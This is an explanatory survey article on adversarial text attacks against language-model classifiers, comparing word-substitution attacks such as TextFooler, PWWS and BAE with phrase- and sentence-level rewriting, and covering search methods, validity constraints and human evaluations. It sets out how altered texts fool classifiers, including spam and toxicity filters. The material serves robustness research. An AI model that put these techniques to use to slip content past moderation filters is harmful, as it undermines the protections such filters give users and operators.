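# Phrase-level and sentence-level adversarial attacks on language models as an alternative to word substitution

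## What is an adversarial text, and what makes one valid?

An adversarial text is a text altered so that a language model misjudges it, although human readers would judge it as they did the original. Most research concerns classifiers, programs that sort texts into fixed classes, such as spam or not spam, toxic or not toxic, and favourable or unfavourable reviews. Attackers write adversarial texts to get something past a filter, while researchers write them to find a model's weaknesses before attackers do, and sometimes to train a more robust model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this kind of "evasion" as an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but gives wrong answers.

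"The quality of the food has really plummeted over the past year," a customer writes in a Yelp restaurant review, adding that the clam chowder is now watery and gross. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, correctly labels this one negative. In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) changed "has really plummeted" to "has also somewhat plummeted", and the classifier switched to positive. Any human reader would still call the review negative, since it still says that the food has plummeted and the chowder is gross. The classifier, a version of the language model BERT that Google released in 2018, was usually right, with 91.8% accuracy on Yelp reviews.

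### The attacker's problem

Write $x$ for the original text, $y$ for the class that people give it, and $F$ for the victim model, the model under attack. The model starts out correct, so $F(x) = y$. The attacker looks for an altered text $x'$ such that

$$F(x') \neq y, \quad \text{while human readers still assign } y \text{ to } x'.$$

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) states the same problem more generally. A goal function $G(F, x')$ is true when the model's output meets the attacker's goal, and constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are each true or false of the pair $(x, x')$. An attack succeeds when the goal function and all the constraints are true. The goal can be any wrong class (untargeted) or one particular wrong class (targeted), and against a translation system it might be to change every word of the output.

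Most of the difficulty comes from the human half of the definition, which requires that the correct label stay the same. Research on adversarial inputs began with images, where an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda and the classifier reports a gibbon. People cannot see the noise, so the correct label does not change. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong et al., 2020) points out that text lacks this guarantee, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Without the requirement that the label stay the same, attacks would be trivial. An attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" in a review and change the classifier's answer, but the new answer would be correct because the review now expresses a different opinion.

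That swap is not valid, because people must still give the altered text its original label. A program can check $F(x') \neq y$ with one call to the model, but Xu and colleagues argue that deciding whether the original label still applies is inherently a human judgement. An attack can't ask a person about each of several thousand candidates, so it relies on automatic substitutes for that judgement. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how good those substitutes are.

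### How an attack runs

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) divides a typical attack into three parts: a transformation that generates candidate texts, a set of constraints that filters out unsuitable ones, and a search algorithm that selects which of the rest to try on the victim model. The scheme comes from the software library presented in *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which counts the goal function as a fourth component and rebuilds 16 published attacks from such interchangeable parts.

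Transformations differ in the unit they change. A word substitution attack replaces single words, usually with supposed synonyms. For example, changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" moved a BERT classifier's prediction from 99% positive to 100% negative. A phrase-level attack replaces a span of one or more words with another span, which may differ in length, as in the restaurant review above. A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole sentence by paraphrasing it or changing its syntax or style, so the customer's complaint might become "Over the past year the food here has gone badly downhill". Adding a new sentence without changing the existing ones is a separate technique called insertion.

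Papers differ in how they name the levels of attack. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses "sentence-level" for the manipulation of groups of words within a sentence, which would include phrase-level attacks. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides attacks into character, word and sentence levels, with paraphrase at the sentence level and no separate level for phrases.

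The number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the text. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible substitutes, there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. The customer's first sentence has twelve words, so five substitutes for each word give about 2.2 billion altered versions.

Constraints cut this down. A filter might require that a replacement be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, or that the new sentence score above some threshold of similarity to the old one. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define the search space as whatever survives:

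$$S(x) = \{\, T(x) \mid C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j \,\}$$

where $T(x)$ is a text that the transformation can produce from $x$. The search then hunts through $S(x)$ for a text that flips the model, usually guided by how far each candidate lowers the probability of the correct class.

A common method that needs relatively few queries to the model is greedy search with word importance ranking. The attacker deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct class changes. The attacker then replaces words one at a time, starting with those whose deletion changed it most, and keeps the most damaging substitute for each. Beam search keeps several of the best partial results instead of one. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation maintain a population of altered texts and recombine them. The more thorough methods succeed more often but need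 more queries. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from word vectors, Yoo and colleagues measured 33.7% success for the deletion-ranking method at an average of 189 queries, and 47.2% for particle swarm optimisation at 20,279.

Changing the search space had a much larger effect. Yoo and colleagues ran plain greedy search on the same model and reviews with three combinations of synonym source and filters, and its success rates were 39.5%, 63.2% and 93.2%. So a high success rate can mean either a clever attack or a permissive standard for acceptable rewrites, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

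How an attacker searches also depends on what they can see of the victim. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, sort attacks into four classes by access:

- Gradient-based attacks, also called white-box attacks, need the model's internals. The attacker can compute directly how sensitive the model's error is to each word.
- Score-based attacks need only the output probabilities, for instance "negative, 97%".
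- Decision-based attacks need only the final label, "negative".
- Blind attacks use no information from the victim at all.

Of the three kinds of attack that get any feedback from the model, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) rates the label-only kind the most challenging. An edit that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 55% is great progress, but an attacker who sees only the label can't tell, because the label hasn't changed.

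An attack must query the victim model each time it needs feedback, and Zang and colleagues cite a score-based attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average per adversarial text. They doubt that anyone could do this to a real service. They also class early paraphrase attacks as blind and complain that these attacks cannot guarantee validity. But paraphrase attacks need not be blind, since they can use the victim's probabilities just as word-level attacks can. The attack by Lei and colleagues does this.

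### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues propose four constraints for the filters to enforce, and illustrate each by violating it in an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The altered text says the same thing | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
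| Overlap | The text stays close to the original, character by character | "a 5umm3r's day", with more such misspellings |
| Absence of suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The last row is grammatical enough and keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never used "gonna", so a reader who knows the period will suspect tampering. Suspicion depends on the setting, and a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework may look strange in an academic paper.

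Not every attacker needs to meet all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker has to keep the grammar correct, but someone circulating an illegal PDF may not care whether it looks unmodified, since its readers know it has been tampered with and want it anyway. (Whether attacks in general must go unnoticed is disputed.) In the classification of Morris and colleagues, attacks by general paraphrase aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion, but not to keep overlap with the original. Overlap is the only constraint that a program can compute exactly, without judgement, so an attacker who rewrites whole sentences has to rely entirely on the other three.

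Checking meaning, suspicion and grammar requires human judges, at least to calibrate the automatic checks. Morris and colleagues ask judges to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the changes preserve the passage's meaning, and require an average of at least 4. They object to asking how "similar" two texts are, as earlier studies did, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. To test for suspicion, judges see a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and guess which is which. If the altered texts raise no suspicion, judges do no better than chance, which is 50% when the mix is even. A rule-based checker does most of the grammar checking. Published attacks often fail such tests even though they are presented as meeting the constraints, as Morris and colleagues found for two well-known word substitution attacks.

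### Same label, different meaning

Label preservation requires that people put the altered text in the same class as the original. Meaning preservation, which is usually much stricter, requires the two texts to mean the same thing.

Another review in the Lei paper opens with "Excellent food" at an out-of-the-way place. The attack replaced that phrase with "I had nothing but fun", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new opening is still clearly favourable, so the correct label is still positive. But the customer had praised the food, which the new opening doesn't mention. This change in meaning doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to corrupt a restaurant's automatic rating, but it would matter to a spammer whose message has to reach the reader intact.

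An edit that keeps a text's meaning normally keeps its label too, but Morris and colleagues construct an exception. If the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Label preservation is hard to measure even on its own. Lei and colleagues asked volunteers whether the modified words "mean the same thing" as the ones they replaced and, in a separate task, whether any modification flipped the original sentiment. The second question is about the altered words, not the whole review. In the chowder review, a rival attack replaced "plummeted" with "soared", which obviously flips that word's sentiment. But the chowder is still watery and gross, so someone reading the entire review might well still call it negative. The same altered text could therefore fail under one wording of the question and pass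 under another.

### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the victim model errs because of the attack. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 reviews and an attacker flips 72 of those 90. The success rate is 80%. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, which here is 18% because the classifier is still right about 18 of the 100 reviews. Papers also calculate the success rate differently. Yoo and Qi divide by all attempted attacks, while *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* divides by the number of adversarial examples, which could leave out attempts that never produced a candidate. Neither calculation includes a human check of validity.

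Edit distance is the share of words that an editor must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Changing "has really plummeted" to "has also somewhat plummeted" takes one replacement and one insertion, so the distance for the twelve-word sentence is 2/12, or about 0.17. It measures only how much of the text changed, so inserting "not" counts as one edit, the same as inserting "very".

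Perplexity expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of $n$ words (in practice tokens, which may be pieces of words),

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

so a perplexity of 50 corresponds, roughly, to the model choosing among 50 equally likely words at each step. Researchers take low values as a sign of fluency. Lei and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and got 51.5 for the original Yelp reviews against 101.1 for versions altered by TextFooler, a word substitution attack. Automatic judgements of fluency can go badly wrong. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to rate linguistic acceptability, and it rated word salad as very acceptable. They switched to sentence probabilities.

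A similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning. An encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, produces vectors $u$ and $v$ for the two texts, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. With a threshold of 0.9, a candidate scoring 0.85 is rejected. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, has a correlation of 0.782 on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, and a BERT model tuned for the task has 0.865. Those figures are decent, but an attack searches many candidates and may well find pairs that the encoder gets wrong.

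An entailment check uses a model that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The food has got worse" follows from the customer's complaint, "the food has improved" contradicts it, and "I had nothing but fun" does neither. To test for equal meaning, the check has to run in both directions. "The food and the service have got worse" entails "the food has got worse", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one because it leaves out the service. Such a check can catch a change that reverses the meaning but keeps most of the words. However, the model can also be wrong. The BERT system that Lei and colleagues attacked on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, was right 84.0% of the time on unaltered text.

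## What goes wrong when attackers replace single words?

Much of the criticism of word substitution concerns TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) offered as a baseline in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% while replacing fewer than one word in seven. Some of its changes are hard to object to, but most are much worse. In one of the better examples, a film critic complained of characters who, "cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM classifier, an older kind of neural network, then classified the review as positive.

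### How TextFooler chooses its words

TextFooler is a score-based attack that runs a greedy search with word importance ranking. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the victim gives to the correct class $y$, and let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the deletion alone is enough to flip the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new class, which moves such words up the ranking. It leaves out stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. Then it works down the ranking and does the following for each word:

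1. Collect up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's vector.
2. Discard those that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the new text too low a similarity score.
4. If any surviving candidate flips the prediction, use the one with the highest similarity score and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class and go on to the next word.

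Morris and colleagues give the cut-off for word vectors as 0.5, which would admit looser synonyms.

Jin and colleagues had human judges check 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered items from SNLI, an entailment dataset. The judges' labels for the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI items. When asked whether the two versions were similar, the judges gave average scores of 0.91 out of 1 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI items. But only two people did each task, and Morris and colleagues object to using the word "similar" in the question.

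Jin and colleagues also list errors they noticed themselves. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In another sentence, "biking" became "motorcycle". Changing "kid" to "girl" might be harmless in a film review, but it matters in SNLI, because a sentence about a running kid doesn't establish that a girl is running.

### Where the candidate words come from

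"Testify" ended up in that sentence only because step 1 listed it as a synonym for "shows". Attackers usually get their candidates from a thesaurus, word vectors or a language model.

The thesaurus is normally WordNet, an English database that lists each word's senses and a set of synonyms for each sense. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) introduced a WordNet-based attack called PWWS and reported that people found its changes hard to perceive. The PWWS code in the TextAttack library imports only two constraints, which prevent the attack from changing the same word twice or changing stop words. Neither compares meanings, so PWWS depends entirely on WordNet to supply suitable words.

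TextFooler uses word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar ways. Since people also use opposites in similar ways ("a good film", "a bad film"), a process called counter-fitting first pulls the vectors of synonyms together and pushes those of antonyms apart.

Other attacks, such as BERT-Attack and BAE, get their candidates from a masked language model, a model such as BERT that learns by predicting hidden words. The attacker takes the model's best guesses for a word's position, with the original word either hidden or left visible. These guesses usually suit the sentence, but they may not mean the same as the original word. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that "hate" fits in "I like this movie" as well as "like" does.

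Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many of the replacement words were synonyms in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT topic classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

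Their example of a wrong sense is the film review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". But a travel agent can recommend that you stay at home, and for that sense WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms of every sense, so it may well change the review to "I highly urge it".

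A program decided which sense each word had, so some replacements are probably in the wrong category, but only a great many such mistakes would turn 20% into a majority.

For the other sources, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and collected 30 candidates for each. On average the 30 candidates broke down like this:

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
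|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When the word is hidden, an attacker would have to go through about a dozen such lists to find a single synonym in the right sense. However, the problem is less serious than the last column suggests, because WordNet's synonym sets are small and a replacement outside them can still leave a negative review negative. Chiang and Lee describe most of these words as unrelated to the original, but they did not ask human judges to rate them.

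### Why the filters let bad words through

Filtering doesn't make up for a poor list of candidates. Chiang and Lee tested three common filters, and all three let many bad candidates through.

A threshold on word-vector similarity is good at removing antonyms and random words. It scored 0.980 at telling right-sense synonyms from antonyms (1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). It scored only 0.627 at telling them from wrong-sense synonyms, and 0.433 at telling them from other forms of the same word. The last score is worse than guessing because a word's vector tends to be closer to its other forms than to its right-sense synonyms. An attacker who raises the threshold to get better synonyms may therefore get more errors like "recommends" for "recommend".

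The sentence encoder did no better. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news item with random common words, and the similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set their threshold for this score at around 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave almost the same scores as replacing them with synonyms. The encoder produces similar vectors for any two texts that share most of their words, even if the differing words reverse the meaning, and word substitution always produces such texts.

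Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, on 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to wrong forms, and LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors per item.

### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues had already tried to fix the filters. They first asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and by an attack that uses a genetic algorithm preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the required 4. For example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

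About 38% of the altered texts contained more grammatical errors than their originals, including some that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, the grammar checker LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. The true number of errors is probably higher, because LanguageTool misses some verb errors.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to find thresholds at which people would agree that the meaning had survived. They ended up with 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added LanguageTool as a further filter. With the same search method as TextFooler, the stricter attack had far less success against BERT:

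| Dataset | Success of TextFooler | Success with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR, short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The texts that passed these checks were better. Their average ratings for meaning were between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets, and judges trying to pick out altered film reviews were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. The word-vector threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the attack success rate on Yelp rose back to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* presents the results as a warning to the library's users and recommends deriving thresholds from human judgements.

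The reason the success rate collapsed is less clear. Perhaps very few valid word substitutions fool BERT. But the new thresholds may also have thrown out valid texts, and Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that they did, since a high word-vector threshold favours other forms of the same word over true synonyms. In the stricter attack's output, Chiang and Lee often found wrong verb forms that LanguageTool had missed. Morris and colleagues print a milder example, in which "Skip the film" became "Skip the films" and the classifier's prediction changed.

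### What 378 readers thought

Early human evaluations were small. TextFooler's used two judges per task, and Morris and colleagues had ten participants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people and showed them reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

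Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. Since they also mislabeled some originals, only the difference of about 17 points is a fair measure of the damage. They judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, against 21.4% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified 52.4% of the changed words.

The nine attacks differed a great deal:

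| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

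For IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the share for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, readers labeled the texts little better than chance. Ren et al. had claimed that people hardly notice the changes made by PWWS, but these readers suspected changes in about two thirds of its texts.

The suspicion figures are probably somewhat high for everyday reading, because the questionnaire explained that a program might have replaced some of the words. Few people consider that possibility when they read restaurant reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled texts evenly across all levels of alteration up to 40% of the words, and they note that real attacks may produce a different mix. Suspicion rose with the number of altered words, which may help explain the low figure for FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack, because it never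 changed more than 20% of a text. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label.

The last column shows how differently an attack can do on label and on meaning. TextFooler kept the label nearly as often as an untouched review did, but its meaning rating of 2.47 lies between "somehow" and "almost" on the questionnaire's scale. The gap also makes sense of some much worse results from Zhou and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful only if the altered text stayed close to the original in meaning. In their pilot study, both human judges and GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, checked the output of five attacks:

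| Attack | Reported success | Success after human check | Success after GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

After the human check, the attack with the highest reported success ranked last. A2T, which Yoo and Qi designed for adversarial training, has more filters than the others and ranked first despite having the lowest reported success. Zhou and colleagues' standard is too strict for an attacker who only needs to preserve the label, and TextFooler looks much more useful in Dyrmishi and colleagues' table. If the attacker needs to preserve the whole message, the 17.8% figure is more accurate.

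### Is the word the wrong unit?

These studies mostly tested words that a program had chosen badly, so they don't show that attackers should switch to rewriting phrases or sentences. An attacker can still replace single words but choose them better. For example, Chiang and Lee suggest that PWWS could identify which sense of "recommend" is meant before it looks for synonyms.

The differences between attacks also suggest that the problem lies in the choice of replacement words. BAE and CLARE take their candidates from masked language models, and readers gave their texts the correct label 55.4% of the time. For TextFooler and FGA, which take theirs from counter-fitted vectors, the figures were 85.9% and 84.2%. If replacing single words were the main problem, it is hard to see why these attacks would differ so much.

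Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they changed only the filter. They had GPT-4 score altered texts from 1 to 5 for how well each kept the original's meaning, and trained a small language model on about 12,000 of these scores. They then used the resulting model, AVLLM, as a filter inside A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. For short film reviews, the average results of the four attacks were:

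| Filter | Raw success | Success counting valid texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own filters | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| Sentence encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% |
| Sentence encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| AVLLM, at least 3 out of 5 | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| AVLLM, at least 4 out of 5 | 24.5% | 19.8% |

A strict threshold on the sentence encoder blocked nearly all the attacks, much as it did for Morris and colleagues. But with AVLLM at a threshold of 3, the same attacks found more valid texts than with their own filters. The increase was even larger on SST-2, another set of film reviews, from 19.2% to 42.5%. So the encoder would have rejected many valid word substitutions, and the success rates of 5% to 15% under the stricter filters probably understate what word substitution can do.

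This evaluation is somewhat circular, because GPT-4 decided which texts were valid and its scores had also trained the filter, AVLLM. In a separate check, however, AVLLM agreed with human scores 86% of the time. The texts it let through can still be strange. Where TextFooler had changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever", the version with AVLLM produced "the noblest movie ever". In another review, "it really wasn't worth seeing" became "it almost wasn't needed seeing". A reader can perhaps guess what the reviewer thought, but would find the wording unnatural.

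These results don't show whether the word-level attacks of 2025 and 2026 have improved. Zhou and colleagues attacked BERT and two other small classifiers, but no larger language models. Their filter also raised the average time per successful text from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds, which gives attackers a reason to skip it. A higher success rate would be little evidence of whether a newer attack is better, since BAE had a rate of 99.6% before anyone checked its output.

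People should do much better than programs at replacing words if the only problem is badly chosen words, because people know what "recommend" means in context. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this with 43 crowdworkers in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. The workers had to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. After each attempt they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed, and coloured highlights showed them which words most affected its prediction.

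The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews. A separate group of people judged that only 58% of the successful texts had kept their sentiment, so the workers produced a valid adversarial text for roughly 28% of the reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successful texts kept their sentiment. The workers' texts were not significantly more natural than TextFooler's. But the workers needed an average of only 10.9 queries for each successful text that kept its sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

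The experiment shows that people can produce valid word substitutions by hand, but it is weak evidence that better word choice would fix the method. The same workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could ignore meaning and grammar, so those requirements nearly halved their success rate. They also succeeded 80% of the time when they wrote adversarial reviews from scratch, which hints that more freedom might help. Mozes and colleagues did not analyse these texts further, but they do ask whether valid adversarial texts require a shift to phrases.

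TextFooler's 93% is less impressive than it looks next to the human result, because keeping the sentiment of a long review is not very hard. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". This reversed the remark, but the judges still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it was clearly negative. Mozes and colleagues also left out 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly between positive and negative, and these may well include some of the most damaged ones.

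A fair test of whether changing phrases works better than changing single words would run the same attack twice, with the same filters and judges, and let it change phrases in only one run. Neither Dyrmishi and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues included sentence-level attacks, so their results can't show that rewriting sentences would do better.

Replacing only single words should still limit an attacker, because good synonyms are scarce. WordNet has exactly one for "recommend" in the film review. With one substitute for each word instead of five, a twelve-word sentence has 4,095 altered versions instead of 2.2 billion. Many words have no true synonym.

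## What can a rewritten phrase or sentence change that a replaced word cannot?

Good synonyms are scarce, but people rarely need them to say the same thing differently. They can use more words or fewer, turn a sentence around or change its tone. Suppose a tenant writes in a review of her flat: "When the boiler kicked the bucket last winter, the landlord sent a plumber within two hours." An attacker who may only replace single words has to find synonyms for "boiler", "plumber" and so on. Rewriting adds at least eight other options:

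| Freedom | Example | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing length | "the landlord" becomes "the owner of the building" | A phrase |
| Replacing an idiom as a unit | "kicked the bucket" becomes "stopped working" | A phrase |
| Repairing grammar around a change | "a plumber" becomes "an engineer" | A phrase |
| Hedging | "within two hours" becomes "within two hours or so" | A phrase |
| Moving a clause | "The landlord sent a plumber within two hours when the boiler kicked the bucket last winter." | The sentence |
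| Switching active and passive | "When the boiler kicked the bucket last winter, a plumber was sent by the landlord within two hours." | The sentence |
| Splitting or merging sentences | "The boiler kicked the bucket last winter. The landlord sent a plumber within two hours." | The sentence |
| Changing style | "boiler died last winter & the landlord had a plumber round in 2 hrs" | The sentence |

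An idiom has a meaning that its separate words don't have, so an attacker must replace the whole phrase at once. In a sentence about a boiler that "kicked the bucket", word-by-word substitution might produce "booted the pail", which readers wouldn't take to mean that the boiler had broken.

Grammar also limits what an attack can do by replacing one word at a time. Changing only "plumber" to "engineer" leaves "a engineer", and TextFooler can't correct the article because it never replaces stop words. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, describe the same problem with "i am". If BERT predicts the first word with "am" still in place, it will probably produce "i" again. Their attack, RewritingSampler, can therefore replace several adjacent words in one step.

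Hedging weakens a claim without reversing it, as "somewhat plummeted" did in the chowder review. A single word can sometimes do the hedging, for example if "somewhat" replaces "really", but the tenant's sentence has no such word to replace. (The word-level attack CLARE can also insert words and merge neighbouring ones, as Lei and colleagues point out, so the border between word-level and phrase-level attacks isn't sharp.)

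The last four changes need the whole sentence because they affect words that are far apart. To split the tenant's sentence, for instance, the attacker has to drop "When" at the beginning and put a full stop in the middle. Moving the clause is especially useful to an attacker who has run out of synonyms, since it needs no new words.

RewritingSampler changed the passive "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" to the active "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and a topic classifier moved the item from world news to business. Both versions have eight words and differ in only four positions, where "Turkey" became "EU", "is" became "puts", "put" became "Turkey" and "EU" became "full". None of these pairs are synonyms, so TextFooler's filters should reject them all, yet the new sentence makes sense. Xu and colleagues say that its meaning hasn't changed, which is slightly generous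 because the new version adds "full" and specifies that the EU is putting Turkey on track.

### The size of the search space

Suppose an attacker has 50 candidates for each position, the most that TextFooler collects for a word. Replacing all three words of "kicked the bucket" then gives $50^3 = 125{,}000$ options. Now let the replacement be anywhere from one to six words long. This is roughly what Lei and colleagues allow, since they draw each new word from the 50 that a language model finds most probable and let a phrase grow by up to three words. The number of options becomes

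$$\sum_{m=1}^{6} 50^m = 15{,}943{,}877{,}550$$

or about 15.9 billion, which is more than 127,000 times as many. Some 98% of them are six words long.

The figure of 15.9 billion greatly overstates the power of rewriting, because most of those options are nonsense in this sentence and many of the rest don't say that the boiler broke. An attacker also couldn't try them all. At 100 queries a second, 125,000 options would take about 21 minutes, but 15.9 billion would take five years. For comparison, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler used an average of 827 queries per Yelp review against BERT.

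So an attacker can try only a tiny sample, and a larger space helps only if that sample contains good candidates. Lei and colleagues sample 5,000 candidates per phrase, about one in every 3.2 million of the options in the calculation above. On Yelp, their attack succeeded on 38.8% of reviews with 10 candidates, 97.6% with 500, and 98.5% with 10,000. Beyond 500, the extra candidates mostly made the changes smaller, as the edit distance fell from 0.22 to 0.16. The attack took about a minute per adversarial text.

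In Xu and colleagues' experiments on news items, replacing more words at a time sometimes weakened the attack. RewritingSampler generated 100 rewrites of each item, replacing one, three or five adjacent words at a time, and only rewrites that passed a limit on similarity and fluency counted. Under a loose limit, replacing five words at a time reduced the classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 55.6% for one word at a time. Under a strict limit, accuracy was 81.5% with five words and 76.8% with one. Replacing more words at a time produces more varied sentences, but fewer of them stay close to the original.

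TextFooler was less effective than RewritingSampler under both limits, leaving the target model with accuracies of 66.7% and 84.0%. However, the comparison favours RewritingSampler, because it chooses its changes using nearly the same word-vector similarity measure as the limits, whereas TextFooler uses a different encoder.

### What the attacker gives up

Rewriting gives up the overlap constraint, and with it a simple way to limit how far a text can drift. Xu and colleagues write down the usual limit for word substitution. If the original text $x$ has $l$ words and the altered text $u$ has the same number, the permitted texts are

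$$\Delta_k(x) = \Big\{ u : \sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[x_i \neq u_i] \le k \ \text{ and } \ \cos\big(E(x_i), E(u_i)\big) \ge \epsilon \text{ for every } i \Big\}$$

where $E$ gives the vector for a word. In plain terms, at most $k$ words may change, and each new word must be close to the one it replaces.

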